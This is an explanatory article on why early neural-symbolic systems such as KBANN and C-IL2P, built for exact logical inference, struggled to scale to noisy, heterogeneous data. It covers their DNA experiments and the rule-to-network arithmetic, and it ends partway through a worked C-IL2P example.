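# Why early neural-symbolic systems for exact logical inference did not scale to noisy, heterogeneous data

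## Logic, neural networks and the first attempts to join them

A neural-symbolic system combines a neural network with explicit symbols and rules. The symbols come from the older tradition in artificial intelligence, which treats reasoning as the manipulation of statements. The network comes from connectionism, which tries to explain or reproduce intelligent behaviour with large numbers of simple connected units. Between about 1990 and 2005, several research groups built neural-symbolic systems for hard inference, meaning deduction in which each statement is either true or false and a conclusion either follows or does not. The designers of some of these systems could prove that the network computed exactly what the rules entail, but practical use lagged well behind. In their 2005 survey, *Dimensions of Neural-symbolic Integration*, Bader and Hitzler found that the theory was fairly mature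 but had not yet been tested extensively on real application data.

### Rules, facts and what follows from them

A small example from Shastri and Ajjanagadde (1990), in *From Simple Associations to Systematic Reasoning*, is enough to introduce the logic. If someone gives a recipient an object, the recipient comes to own it, and owners can sell what they own. Written as a logic program, a set of if-then rules and facts from which a machine computes conclusions, this becomes:

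```
owns(y, z)       if   gives(x, y, z)
can-sell(y, z)   if   owns(y, z)
gives(john, mary, book)
```

The letters x, y and z are variables, and john, mary and book are individuals. The program is written in first-order logic, which has objects, relations and variables, so one rule covers every giver, recipient and gift. Propositional logic has no variables, and its smallest parts are whole statements. It might represent "John gave Mary the book" as the single symbol p and "Mary owns the book" as q. The rule "q if p" then does not show that both statements concern Mary.

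Grounding turns a first-order program into a propositional one by replacing each rule with all its instances for particular individuals. With three individuals, the first rule has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 instances and the second has 9, including nonsensical ones such as the book giving John to Mary. The resulting program is built from 45 ground atoms, which are basic statements about named individuals with no variables, such as owns(mary, book). For n individuals the two rules have n³ + n² instances, so a thousand individuals produce just over a billion. If the language also contains function symbols, which build nested expressions such as mother-of(mother-of(mary)), the number of ground atoms is infinite.

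To find what follows from a program P, logicians use its consequence operator, written T_P. It maps a set I of true atoms to the atoms that the program derives from I in one step:

```
T_P(I) = all ground atoms A for which P has a ground instance
         "A if B1, ..., Bk" with every one of B1, ..., Bk in I
```

A fact counts as a rule with no conditions, so it appears in every output. T_P applied to the empty set returns gives(john, mary, book). A second application adds owns(mary, book), and a third adds can-sell(mary, book). A fourth returns the same three atoms, so this set is a fixed point of the operator. Van Emden and Kowalski (1976), in *The Semantics of Predicate Logic as a Programming Language*, defined this fixed-point reading of programs and connected it to the standard account of logical truth. For a program without negation, the smallest fixed point contains exactly the ground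 atoms that follow from the program. If a program contains negation, repeated application may never reach a fixed point. For example, the one-line program "p if not p" sends the empty set to {p} and {p} back to the empty set.

The operator matters for neural networks because it is an ordinary function. If 1 stands for a true atom and 0 for any other, T_P for the grounded example maps one list of 45 zeros and ones to another. A neural network also maps one list of numbers to another.

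### Units, weights and learning

A unit in a neural network receives numbers x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total s through an activation function f:

```
s = w1·x1 + ... + wn·xn + b,      y = f(s)
```

Designers usually arrange units in layers: input units hold the data, output units hold the answer, and hidden units lie between them.

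In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts studied units whose activation function is a threshold, so the output is 1 if s is above zero and 0 otherwise. Such units can act as logical connectives. A unit with two inputs, both weights at 1 and a bias of −1.5 computes "and". Raising the bias to −0.5 gives "or", and a single weight of −1 with a bias of 0.5 gives "not". McCulloch and Pitts could combine these units into a network equivalent to any finite state machine, a device that moves among a fixed number of states as it reads its input. Any network of n threshold units is also equivalent to a finite state machine, since it has only 2ⁿ states. *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2017) calls this work "arguably the first neural-symbolic system". The ground rule that leads from gives(john, mary, book) to owns(mary, book) needs just one connection,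 with a weight of 1 and a bias of −0.5. But the designer has to choose every weight and bias by hand, and the network does not learn.

Learning became practical with backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams presented in 1986. The weights start at random values. The trainer presents an example, compares the output y with the desired output t, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. With the error measured as E = ½(y − t)², the effect of one weight in a single unit is

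```
∂E/∂wi = (y − t) · f′(s) · xi
```

where f′(s) is the slope of the activation function. For weights in earlier layers the calculation runs backwards through the network and picks up a further slope factor at each layer. This is why backpropagation needs smooth functions. A threshold has slope zero everywhere except at the jump, where it has no slope at all, so the formula gives no direction in which to move the weight.

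The usual replacement was the sigmoid, f(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and has slope y(1 − y) at output y. The slope is 0.25 at an output of 0.5, about 0.01 at 0.99, and about 0.001 at 0.999. A unit with an output this close to its limit is saturated, and training barely changes its weights. This creates a trade-off between logic and learning, because a sigmoid unit imitates a logical gate best when its output is close to 0 or 1, where it learns most slowly.

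Networks also differ in how they represent symbols. In a local representation, one unit or one fixed group of units stands for one symbol, as with the unit for owns(mary, book) above. In a distributed representation, a symbol is a pattern over many units, each shared by many symbols. Training tends to produce distributed representations even when no one designs them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the example of NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text. It represented vowels and consonants as two characteristic patterns across all its hidden units, with no unit dedicated to either. Distributed patterns survive damage fairly well, and similar patterns can stand for similar things, so what a network learns about one carries over to others. But they are harder to interpret than local representations. An engineer can wire a rule into local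 units and point to it afterwards, which is one reason most early systems used them.

### Why researchers wanted both

Hand-written rules are brittle. Shastri and Ajjanagadde describe their own rule about giving and owning as a gross oversimplification, since John may only have lent the book or may have stolen it first. Someone has to think of each such exception and write it down. Trained networks cope better with irregularities. Noisy input or the loss of a few units usually makes their answers somewhat worse, whereas a conventional program may fail outright.

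The weakness of neural networks was that nobody could read what they had learned. Bader and Hitzler illustrate this with Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon, which reached professional strength in the 1990s by playing against itself. Its strategies were encoded in its weights, and neither people nor other programs could extract them for reuse. There was also no standard way to give a network an expert's existing knowledge. Training started from random weights and relied entirely on examples, and on the computers of the time it could take days or weeks for an interesting task.

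McCulloch and Pitts wanted to understand the mind, as did Shastri and Ajjanagadde, who asked how slow neurons could support inferences that people draw in a fraction of a second. It would be odd to judge such models only by how well they classify hospital records. Other groups promised better learning systems, so results on real data are a fair test of their work.

### Structure and the variable binding problem

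Researchers disagreed about whether neural networks could handle structured statements at all. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They claimed that connectionists could explain this only by building a symbol processor out of network parts. Critics replied that symbolic programs are not guaranteed to be systematic either, because that depends on which rules the programmer chooses.

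John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (McCarthy, 1987; published 1988) that connectionist work had a "unary or even propositional fixation", meaning that its examples dealt only with properties of one fixed object. One well-known network classified rooms from features such as whether the room contains a stove. McCarthy could not see how it might learn to recognise a butler's pantry, which is defined by its location between the kitchen and the dining room.

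Both objections stem from the problem of variable binding, or keeping track of which individual fills which role in a relation during reasoning. Suppose a network has one unit each for John, Mary and the book, and represents "John gave Mary the book" by switching on all three. It would switch on the same three units for "Mary gave John the book". The problem gets worse when the network must represent two facts at once. Shastri and Ajjanagadde point out that a careless encoding of "John gave Mary Book1" and "Susan bought Car7" can produce the "ghost fact" that Susan gave John Car7.

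A simple remedy for facts that never change is to add dedicated units that tie each individual to its role, but reasoning creates new facts. To apply the first rule of the example, the network has to move the individual in the recipient role of gives to the owner role of owns, carry the gift over too, and drop the giver. It must do this even for individuals that no one anticipated when wiring the network, and then pass the result on to can-sell.

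Grounding avoids the problem by giving each possible fact its own unit. If owns(mary, book) and owns(john, book) have separate units, the network doesn't need a way to represent who fills which role. But the network grows with the number of possible combinations of relations and objects. Unless the designer ties the units' weights together, training that corrects the rule for Mary doesn't change the rule for John.

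### Insert, train, extract

Most of the research followed, or at least aimed at, a common cycle. The designer translates existing rules into the structure and weights of a network, trains the network on examples, and then reads symbolic rules back out of it (rule extraction). Besold and colleagues list running the network as a further step, since a network that contains rules can also reason with them.

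The cycle is meant to improve rules, as the giving example shows. Each handover is a record with yes-or-no entries for given, lent and owned, and the network starts with the rule "owned if given" as a strong connection. Some of the records are loans, after which the recipient does not own the book, so backpropagation makes the weight from lent to owned strongly negative. If extraction goes well, it produces the better rule "owned if given and not lent", which a person can check and put back into the network. In practice extraction often went less well, and Bader and Hitzler wrote that methods with entirely satisfactory accuracy, efficiency, comprehensibility and soundness were still to be found. McCarthy's complaint also applies to these records, which have a fixed list of properties and no individuals.

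The main systems covered different parts of the neural-symbolic cycle, and in 2005 Bader and Hitzler knew of only a few that covered representation, learning and extraction together.

| Main publication | System | What the network encoded |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | RAAM (recursive auto-associative memory) | Trees and nested terms, as vectors of fixed length |
| 1991 | Pinkas's symmetric networks | Propositional formulas |
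| 1993 | SHRUTI | First-order rules without function symbols |
| 1994 | KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural networks) | Propositional rules, as a starting point for training |
| 1994 | Core Method | The consequence operator of a propositional program, and later approximations for first-order programs |
| 1999 | C-IL2P (connectionist inductive learning and logic programming) | The same operator in sigmoid units, so that backpropagation applies |

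### Three meanings of scaling

An early neural-symbolic system could fail to scale in three separate ways, by being unable to handle more rules and facts, more errors in its data or rules, or more kinds of input. For example, a reasoner may hold a million clean facts but have no way to accept a photograph, and a network that tolerates mislabelled records may work only with a short list of yes-or-no features.

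The number of rules and facts is the easiest of the three to measure. Shastri and Ajjanagadde estimated that a knowledge base of everyday common sense would contain millions of them. Because people reason with that knowledge so quickly, they argued, inference time should depend on the length of the chain of reasoning and not on how much the system knows. They designed their network to meet that standard, and its units and connections increase only in proportion to the rules and facts stored. A grounded network scales much worse, as the billion rule instances for a thousand individuals suggest.

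Even a tiny program can suffer from errors. If John gave the book to Susan but a clerk typed Mary, the consequence operator derives that Mary owns the book and can sell it. Hard inference has no value between true and false to record doubt, so these two false atoms look just like true ones. A faulty rule does more damage than a faulty fact because it produces a false conclusion every time its conditions hold. By contrast, one typing error changes the weights of a network trained on thousands of records only slightly.

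The input also comes in many forms, including text, images, measurements and records with missing values. Besold and colleagues describe the step from theory to application as a move from symbols "denoting an idealised reality" to vectors of real numbers from sensors. Before a rule can apply to a photograph of John handing Mary a book, another process has to recognise the people, the object and the action and produce the atom gives(john, mary, book), and it will sometimes make mistakes. The sentence "Mary got the book from John" expresses the same fact with a different verb and the names in a different order. A blank field in a table is also a problem when a unit has only the values 1 for true and 0 for false, because the blank means the value is unknown.

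## KBANN: hand-written rules refined with DNA data

KBANN follows the full cycle of insertion, training and extraction. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) gives the fullest account of the first two stages. The user supplies a set of hand-written rules about the problem, called a domain theory, and a set of examples labelled with their correct classes. The rules only have to be roughly right. Towell and Shavlik's contribution was to train networks built from logical gates like those of McCulloch and Pitts. They tested the trained networks on real data from molecular biology.

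### Translating rules into a network

Suppose that a domain theory about goods consists of three rules:

```
owned      if   given, not lent
owned      if   ordered, paid, delivered
can-sell   if   owned, legal
```

KBANN's translation has seven steps:

1. Rewrite the rules so that alternatives are separate. The first two rules become "owned1 if given, not lent" and "owned2 if ordered, paid, delivered", together with "owned if owned1" and "owned if owned2".
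2. Map the rules onto a network. Facts become input units, intermediate conclusions become hidden units, final conclusions become output units, and each condition of a rule becomes a weighted connection.
3. Number each unit by its level, which is the length of the longest path from it back to an input. Here owned1 and owned2 are at level 1, owned is at level 2 and can-sell is at level 3.
4. Add extra hidden units at levels the user chooses, if the rules seem to lack a useful concept. This step is optional.
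5. Add input units for features that the rules omit but an expert considers relevant, such as a report of theft.
6. Connect every unit to all units one level higher, with weight zero wherever the rules specify no connection.
7. Add a tiny random number to every weight and bias, so that training does not treat identical units identically.

Steps 4 to 7 hardly change what the network computes at first, but they let training add what the rules lack. For instance, the new connection from the theft report to owned1 starts with a weight near zero, and backpropagation can make that weight strongly negative.

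Every positive condition receives the weight w and every negated condition receives −w. Towell and Shavlik usually set w to 4, which worked well in their trials. A rule with P positive conditions also has a threshold of (P − ½)w. They call this the bias and subtract it from the input, so in the notation used earlier b = −(P − ½)w. The total for a rule is therefore

```
s = 4 × (sum of positive conditions − sum of negated conditions) − 4(P − ½)
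```

For owned2, P is 3 and the threshold is 10. If the goods are ordered, paid for and delivered, the input is 12, so s = 2 and the sigmoid outputs 0.88. If one condition fails, s = −2 and the output is 0.12. For owned1, the threshold is 2. A gift adds 4 to the input, and a loan subtracts 4. A unit that collects alternatives, such as owned, always has the threshold w/2 = 2, so one true alternative is enough to activate it.

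This also shows why step 1 is necessary. If all five conditions were connected directly to owned, "given" alone and "ordered" alone would each contribute 4, so no threshold could accept the gift and reject the unpaid order.

### Long and deep rules lose strength

Towell and Shavlik's informal argument for these settings assumes that a true condition arrives with an activation close to 1. An input unit does supply exactly 1. A true intermediate conclusion supplies only about 0.88, and the shortfall adds up when a rule joins several of them. With five, the arithmetic is:

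```
one true intermediate conclusion:   1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.881
input from five of them:            5 × 4 × 0.881 ≈ 17.62
threshold for P = 5:                (5 − ½) × 4 = 18
total:                              s ≈ 17.62 − 18 = −0.38
output:                             1/(1 + e^0.38) ≈ 0.41
```

All five conditions hold, but the output is below one half, so the conclusion counts as false. In general, s is about 2 − 0.48P for a rule that joins P such conclusions, so a rule with four of them outputs 0.52, just above one half. Depth has a similar effect. A rule with two conditions at 0.88 outputs 0.74, and a rule that joins two conclusions at 0.74 outputs only 0.48.

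A larger weight lets rules be longer before the problem appears. With w = 8, a true conclusion has an activation of 0.98, and a rule can join up to 27 of them. But the slope of the sigmoid at that activation is 0.018, compared with 0.105 at an activation of 0.88, so backpropagation changes the unit's weights much more slowly. A smaller weight makes the loss worse. Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik used a weight of 3 in the first splice-junction experiments, reported in *Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes in DNA Sequences*. At that weight, a rule joining three true conclusions has an output of 0.47. C-IL2P later removed this limit by calculating the weight from the length of the rules.

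KBANN could tolerate this defect because most of the long patterns in its DNA rules refer directly to input units, and training changes the weights anyway. But a network that loses true conclusions after three levels of reasoning is inadequate for exact deduction.

### Training a network that starts out confident

A network built from rules gives confident answers before any training, whether or not they are right. Take the rule "promoter if contact, conformation" from the DNA experiments below. Its threshold is 6. If both conditions have activation 0, then s = −6 and the output y is about 0.0025. Now suppose that the example really is a promoter, so the desired output t is 1. With the usual squared error, the factor that scales every correction to this unit is

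```
(y − t) · y(1 − y) ≈ (−0.9975) × 0.0025 ≈ −0.0025
```

The weights barely change even though the answer is almost completely wrong, because the unit is saturated. An ordinary network avoids this at the start of training because its small random weights keep its outputs near the middle of the range.

Towell and Shavlik replaced the squared error with cross-entropy, as Geoffrey Hinton had suggested. It treats the output as a probability and penalises confident mistakes heavily:

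```
E = −[ t · log(y) + (1 − t) · log(1 − y) ]
∂E/∂s = y − t
```

The slope y(1 − y) cancels out, so the factor in the example becomes −0.9975 (with natural logarithms), about 400 times larger than before. Towell and Shavlik report that the change improved both training time and accuracy on new examples. But the slope cancels only at the output units. Corrections to a hidden unit still include that unit's own slope, so a confident mistake in an intermediate rule remains harder to fix.

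### Finding promoters

The first test concerned promoters, short stretches of DNA just before genes, where the protein RNA polymerase binds. Each example was a string of 57 nucleotides, written as the letters A, G, C and T, with four input units per letter, for 228 inputs in total. There were only 106 examples. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) describes 53 as known promoters from a published compilation and the other 53 as random stretches from a fragment of viral DNA to which the polymerase does not bind.

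Michiel Noordewier derived the rules from the biological literature. They require a promoter to have both contact and conformation. Contact requires patterns in two regions, about 10 and 35 letters before the start of the gene, and each region has four alternative patterns, such as TATAAT. Conformation, the twist of the DNA, has four more. Before training, these rules classified none of the 106 sequences as a promoter, because they require every letter of a pattern to match and real promoters vary. Even the most regular letters in the minus-10 patterns appear only about 85% of the time.

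Towell and Shavlik compared KBANN with six methods that learn from examples alone, including a plain neural network, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classification, and with two methods proposed by biologists. They tested each of the 106 sequences in turn after training on the other 105. With eleven orderings of the data and ten sets of initial weights, this meant training 11,660 networks. KBANN made the fewest errors. The scoring was lenient for every method, because a sequence counted as an error only if it was misclassified in most of the eleven orderings.

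KBANN was also compared with other systems that start from rules, which was a harder test. EITHER makes minimal corrections to the rules with the help of a decision-tree learner. Labyrinth-k turns the rules into a hierarchy of concepts and revises the hierarchy. KBANN's error rate was at least five percentage points lower than that of both systems across the range of training-set sizes. FOCL learns first-order rules, so it can use variables, which KBANN cannot. The original promoter rules put every example in the same class, so FOCL needed a slightly modified version. With 80 training examples, FOCL's error rate was 14.2% and KBANN's was 7.5%.

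The gap is proportionally large but amounts to only about two errors. On 26 test sequences, an error rate of 7.5% is about two errors and 14.2% is between three and four, although KBANN's figure is an average over repeated trials. The FOCL result also came from a separate study.

Some of KBANN's lead came from backpropagation, which did better on these data than the learning methods inside EITHER and Labyrinth-k. But KBANN also reduced the error of its underlying method by a larger proportion than the other two systems did, so it made better use of the rules. In their 1993 paper, Towell and Shavlik offer a plausible reason. A promoter works if enough of several possible bonds form between the DNA and the protein. A unit with a threshold can easily represent "at least three of these five", while a symbolic system that edits strict if-then rules needs a separate rule for each combination. DNA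 may therefore suit KBANN unusually well.

To find out which part of the translation helped, Towell and Shavlik built networks with KBANN's structure but random weights. These did no better than plain networks and took longer to train. Towell and Shavlik also tried plain networks connected mainly to the letters mentioned in the rules. The best of these, which had 15% of the remaining connections added at random, beat a fully connected network but was still significantly worse than KBANN. The benefit therefore seems to come from the structure and initial weights together, which supply intermediate concepts, such as a match in the minus-35 region, that a plain network would have to learn.

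### Splice junctions and the effect of more data

The second test had far more data. In higher organisms, cells cut superfluous pieces called introns out of the copied genetic message and join the remaining pieces, called exons. The boundaries between introns and exons are called splice junctions. The task was to decide whether the centre of a 60-letter sequence was an exon-to-intron boundary, an intron-to-exon boundary or neither. Noordewier and colleagues took the boundaries from all primate genes listed as complete in the public database GenBank, and sampled the negative examples from the same genes. This gave 3,190 examples, about half of them negative.

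The initial rules classified 61% of the examples correctly, mostly by answering "neither". They recognised 40% of the intron-to-exon boundaries and just 3% of the exon-to-intron boundaries. Noordewier and colleagues' network had 286 units, but 240 were inputs, 31 were hidden units with fixed weights, and only 12 were trainable hidden units. Four of those 12 did not come from the rules; the researchers had added them to help recognise negative examples.

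Towell and Shavlik drew learning curves for both tasks, measuring the error on held-out examples as the training set grew.

| | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest training sets | KBANN about 20 points better than a plain network | KBANN about 20 points better |
| Largest training sets | KBANN about 4 points better (80 examples) | KBANN about 2 points worse (roughly 2,400 examples) |
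| Examples needed to come close to final accuracy | About 15 for KBANN, more than 50 for a plain network | About a third as many for KBANN |

The reversal on splice junctions appeared in more than one experiment. Noordewier and colleagues had already found that with 100 or fewer training examples, KBANN made less than half as many errors as a plain network, but with the most data its error rate was 6.4%, compared with 5.5% for the plain network. In between, with 900 examples, the result depends on the scoring method. KBANN was 1.2 points behind when Towell and Shavlik took a simple average over runs, and slightly ahead under the more generous scoring they used for their main comparison.

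Towell and Shavlik give two explanations for the weak result. The first is that the splice-junction rules contain too few intermediate concepts, so the network can do little more than add up evidence from individual letters. The second is that the rules keep the network near the solution they describe, while a plain network with plenty of data can find a better one. Towell and Shavlik could not test the first explanation directly because no better set of rules existed, but they thought the learning curve supported the second.

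Other evidence supports both explanations. Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991), in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, added five hidden units to the splice-junction network, each covering a window of 20 letters, and the error fell, so the original rules had left out something useful. An artificial task in Towell and Shavlik's 1993 paper supports the second explanation. They gave KBANN 15 slightly wrong versions of a rule for recognising cases with exactly two of six features. With seven of these versions, the network could not learn its training examples, although a plain network learned the task reliably from 47% of all possible cases. Towell and Shavlik had hoped that KBANN would fall back on learning from scratch, but training got stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves.

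Prior rules are therefore most valuable when data are scarce. Mooney and Shavlik (2021) also describe the gain from this kind of method as largest with few examples in their retrospective, *A Recap of Early Work on Theory and Knowledge Refinement*. Prior rules were a real advantage with 53 known promoters, but a weaker one wherever examples were becoming plentiful.

### Errors in the rules and errors in the data

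Towell and Shavlik tested how wrong the rules could be before they did more harm than good. They damaged the promoter rules at random in several ways, trained the resulting networks and compared them with a plain network. The original rules were already faulty, so the percentages below measure additional damage.

| Damage to the promoter rules | Result |
|---|---|
| Conditions inverted, so that "A" becomes "not A" or the reverse | Worse than a plain network at 30% |
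| Whole rules deleted | Better than a plain network only up to about 10% |
| Irrelevant conditions added | Still better than a plain network at 50% |
| Random rules added | Little effect |

These differences make sense given how KBANN stores rules. An irrelevant condition adds a connection whose weight training can shrink. Deleting a rule removes a hidden unit, and since KBANN cannot create units during training, it has to adapt another rule to cover the missing one. An inverted condition starts with a weight of −4 instead of +4, so it counts against the examples it should support. The result for random rules is weaker evidence of robustness. These rules had four conditions on average, each naming one of four letters, so a typical one matches only one sequence in 256 and probably never affected the outcome.

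Towell and Shavlik concluded that an expert should include any rule or condition that might be useful, but leave out anything plainly false. They also noted that KBANN works best with rules that are too strict, as both sets of DNA rules happened to be. Noordewier did not know this when he wrote them, so he had not tailored them to the method.

The researchers damaged only the rules, not the DNA sequences or the classes of the examples, so these experiments do not show how KBANN copes with errors in data. Natural variation between promoters is not such an error, because a promoter with an unusual letter is still correctly recorded. KBANN might well have tolerated some mislabelled examples, as neural networks often do, but its use of cross-entropy removed one source of protection. David Rumelhart and his colleagues had defended squared error's small corrections to confident answers on the grounds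 that they help a network resist noise. When a confident output disagrees with its label, cross-entropy corrects it just as strongly if the label is wrong as if the label is right.

KBANN could in principle accept data other than DNA letters. Its designers defined encodings for true-or-false features, unordered categories, ordered categories, hierarchies of categories and numbers. For a number, the user divides the range into intervals and KBANN assigns an input unit to each. The unit whose interval is closest to the value gets the most activation. If a value is missing, KBANN sets a true-or-false feature to 0.5 and spreads a category's activation equally over all its possible values, so that the total stays the same. In earlier tests, this gave better results on new examples than setting the units to zero. But Towell and Shavlik's experiments concentrated on categories and true-or-false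 features, and photographs or text would still need a separate step to extract features.

### What KBANN's rules cannot express

KBANN accepts only propositional rules, because the available learning methods could not handle variables. The DNA rules therefore repeat the same patterns for different positions. The pattern TATAAT appears in two promoter rules, one for each of two neighbouring starting positions. The splice-junction theory needs 18 rules to exclude three short "stop" patterns at three positions on each side of a boundary. A rule with a variable for the position could cover all the positions of a pattern. Because KBANN needs a separate rule for each position, what the network learns about TATAAT at one position does not carry over to the next, as with the grounded rules for Mary and John. Towell and Shavlik thought KBANN was unlikely to handle such variables in the near future,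 since there was no suitable way to bind variables inside a neural network.

The rules must also be acyclic, meaning no conclusion can depend on itself, directly or through other rules. This excludes recursive definitions such as "x is an ancestor of z if x is a parent of y and y is an ancestor of z". Towell and Shavlik regarded this restriction as a convenience rather than a basic limit, because methods for training networks with cycles already existed. Richard Maclin and Shavlik later extended KBANN to rules that describe finite-state machines.

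Experts also cannot tell KBANN how sure they are of a rule. Every condition starts with the same weight, although a biologist may know that one letter matters much more than another. Training can adjust the weights later, but the biologist's knowledge would help most at the start.

Finally, KBANN relies on an expert to choose the input features and name the intermediate concepts. If a necessary concept is missing, training tends to make an existing unit represent it, so a unit labelled "minus-35" may come to respond to something else as well. The network may still be accurate, but the label becomes misleading, which is a problem for anyone who wants to extract the rules from the network.

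### Reading the rules back out

Rule extraction from a KBANN network assumes that units keep roughly their original meaning and that their activations are close to 0 or 1. Each unit is then a yes-or-no rule, and extraction means finding the conditions that switch it on. An obvious method is to find every set of connections whose combined weight exceeds the threshold, but the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of connections. Even with a cap on the search, Towell and Shavlik obtained 322 rules for the promoter network.

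Towell and Shavlik's own method, MofN, looks for rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions are true". It groups connections with similar weights, gives each group its average weight, deletes groups that make no difference and readjusts the biases. Their paper *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* gives the example of a unit that has three connections with weights near 6.1, four with weights near 1.1 and a threshold of 10.9. The four weak connections add up to 4.4, so even with one strong connection they reach only 10.5. Two strong connections reach 12.2 on their own. The weak group therefore never affects the result, and the rule is "if at least two of the three strongly weighted conditions are true".

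For promoters, the extracted rules were about as accurate on new sequences as the network, with no statistically significant difference. On the training examples, they agreed with the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for splice junctions. On the few examples that the network got wrong, they agreed with it only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for splice junctions. The rules therefore explain the network's correct answers well but not its mistakes, which a user may care about most.

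The final promoter rules no longer included the conformation rules, which EITHER's revision had also dropped. This suggests that the twist of the DNA mattered less for recognising promoters than the literature had implied. Many of the remaining rules were weighted sums of matching letters and were harder to read than the originals. Towell and Shavlik called them "somewhat murky", though far clearer than the 3,000 connections they came from.

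### Letting the network grow

KBANN's fixed structure was the easiest limit to attack. In *Heuristically Expanding Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, their paper on a successor called TopGen, Opitz and Shavlik (1993) point out that when rules are missing, training can corrupt the correct ones. In a later paper, *Connectionist Theory Refinement*, they removed one rule from a toy theory, built a KBANN network from the rest and trained it on every possible case. The network still could not fully learn which cases made the final conclusion true, so more data of the same kind would not have helped.

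TopGen adds hidden units where they seem to be needed. It counts how often each unit appears to be wrongly on or off across the training examples. It then adds an alternative way to activate units that are wrongly off too often, much like adding a rule, and a further condition to units that are wrongly on too often. It trains each enlarged network, puts it in a queue with the others and continues from the best one. TopGen was significantly more accurate than KBANN on several real problems, but most of the gain came from the first few networks it tried, because every candidate contained the whole original network.

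Opitz and Shavlik's next system, REGENT, searches more widely with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of networks and combines or alters the more successful ones. It can delete units as well as add them, and it trains every new candidate by backpropagation. On three problems from the Human Genome Project, it was significantly more accurate on new examples than both KBANN and TopGen. REGENT needed a great deal of computation, which a parallel version spread over idle workstations. Opitz and Shavlik considered this acceptable because an expert who has written a domain theory would often wait weeks or months for a better one. However, the candidates were still propositional networks, and each new hidden unit had no name, so someone had to work out what it meant.

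## C-IL2P: networks that compute a logic program exactly

A KBANN network can lose a true conclusion after three levels of reasoning. In 1994 Steffen Hölldobler and Yvonne Kalinke published a construction that avoids this loss. They proved that for every propositional logic program there is a three-layer network of threshold units that computes its consequence operator T_P exactly. *Connectionist Model Generation* (Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler, 2007) calls the approach the Core Method because the three-layer network is the core of a larger network with feedback.

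The input and output layers each have one unit per atom, and the hidden layer has one unit per rule. A hidden unit switches on exactly when the input satisfies all the conditions of its rule, and it then switches on the output unit for the rule's conclusion. One pass through the network therefore applies T_P once. Each output unit connects back to the input unit for the same atom, so the next pass applies T_P to the previous result.

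Hölldobler and Kalinke also proved that if the program is acyclic, this feedback network settles into the program's only fixed point from any starting state. A program is acyclic if its atoms can be ranked so that every conclusion ranks above all its conditions. Atoms of the lowest rank depend on no other atoms, so they are correct after one pass, whatever the starting state. Atoms of the next rank depend only on those, so they are correct after two passes, and so on. The program "p if not p" has no such ranking, and its network switches p on and off forever.

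Threshold units made these proofs easy, but they have no usable slope, so backpropagation could not train the core.

### Sigmoid units with a safety margin

Garcez and Zaverucha (1999), in *The connectionist inductive learning and logic programming system*, kept this layout and gave the hidden and output units a sigmoid. Their version runs from −1 to 1:

```
h(s) = 2/(1 + e^(−βs)) − 1
```

The number β sets the steepness and is 1 in all the examples below. A unit counts as true if its activation is at least A_min, a value between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses, and as false if its activation is −A_min or lower.

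A sigmoid never quite reaches 1 or −1, so the designer has to stop small shortfalls from adding up as they do in KBANN. d'Avila Garcez, Lamb and Gabbay (2009), in *Neural-Symbolic Cognitive Reasoning*, set out the proof that this is possible. Take a rule with k conditions. In the weakest case where it should fire, every condition is only just true, and the input to its hidden unit is k·A_min·W. In the strongest case where it should not fire, one condition only just fails and the others hold fully, which gives (k − 1 − A_min)·W. C-IL2P places the threshold exactly halfway between the two:

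```
θ = (1 + A_min)(k − 1)/2 · W
```

The first case must give a larger input than the second, so A_min has to exceed (k − 1)/(k + 1). The weight W must also be large enough for half the gap to push the sigmoid as far as A_min. The same argument applies to an output unit, with the number of rules that share its conclusion, μ, in place of k. Its threshold is (1 + A_min)(1 − μ)/2 · W. If M is the length of the longest rule or the largest number of rules with the same conclusion, whichever is greater, the whole network needs

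```
A_min > (M − 1)/(M + 1)

W ≥ (2/β) · [ln(1 + A_min) − ln(1 − A_min)] / [M(A_min − 1) + A_min + 1]
```

Every layer then restores the margin the next layer relies on. In the KBANN example, a rule joining five true intermediate conclusions had an output of 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it counted as false. With A_min at 0.8 and W at 5.5, C-IL2P's total for such a rule is at least 22 − 19.8 = 2.2, so the output is at least 0.80, which is just enough to count as true. A rule can have any length, and a conclusion can have any number of rules.

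### One query, pass by pass

França, Zaverucha and d'Avila Garcez (2013), in *Fast Relational Learning using Bottom Clause Propositionalization with Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate the translation with a program of three rules:

```
1.  A   if   B, C
2.  B   if   C, not D, E
3.  D   if   E
```

The network has input units for B, C, D and E, three hidden units, and output units for A, B and D. Every feedforward connection has weight W except the one from input D to hidden unit 2, which has weight −W because the rule negates D. Feedback connections with a fixed weight of 1 run from output B to input B and from output D to input D.

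The longest rule has three conditions and no two rules share a conclusion, so M is 3 and A_min must exceed 0.5. If A_min is 0.6, W must be at least 6.93. With W = 7, the hidden units have thresholds of 5.6, 11.2 and 0, and the output units have thresholds of 0.

Suppose that C and E are known to be true, and the question is whether A follows. The inputs for C and E stay at 1, while B and D start at −1. In the first pass, the total for hidden unit 2 is

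```
7·(1) − 7·(−1) + 7·(1) − 11.2 = 9.8
```

so its output is almost exactly 1, and B switches on. After each pass, C-IL2P rounds the outputs to 1 or −1 and copies them back to the inputs.

| Pass | Input B | Input D | Rules that fire | Output A | Output B | Output D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | false | 2 and 3 | false | true | true |
| 2 | true | true | 1 and 3 | true | false | true |
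| 3 | false | true | 3 | false | false | true |
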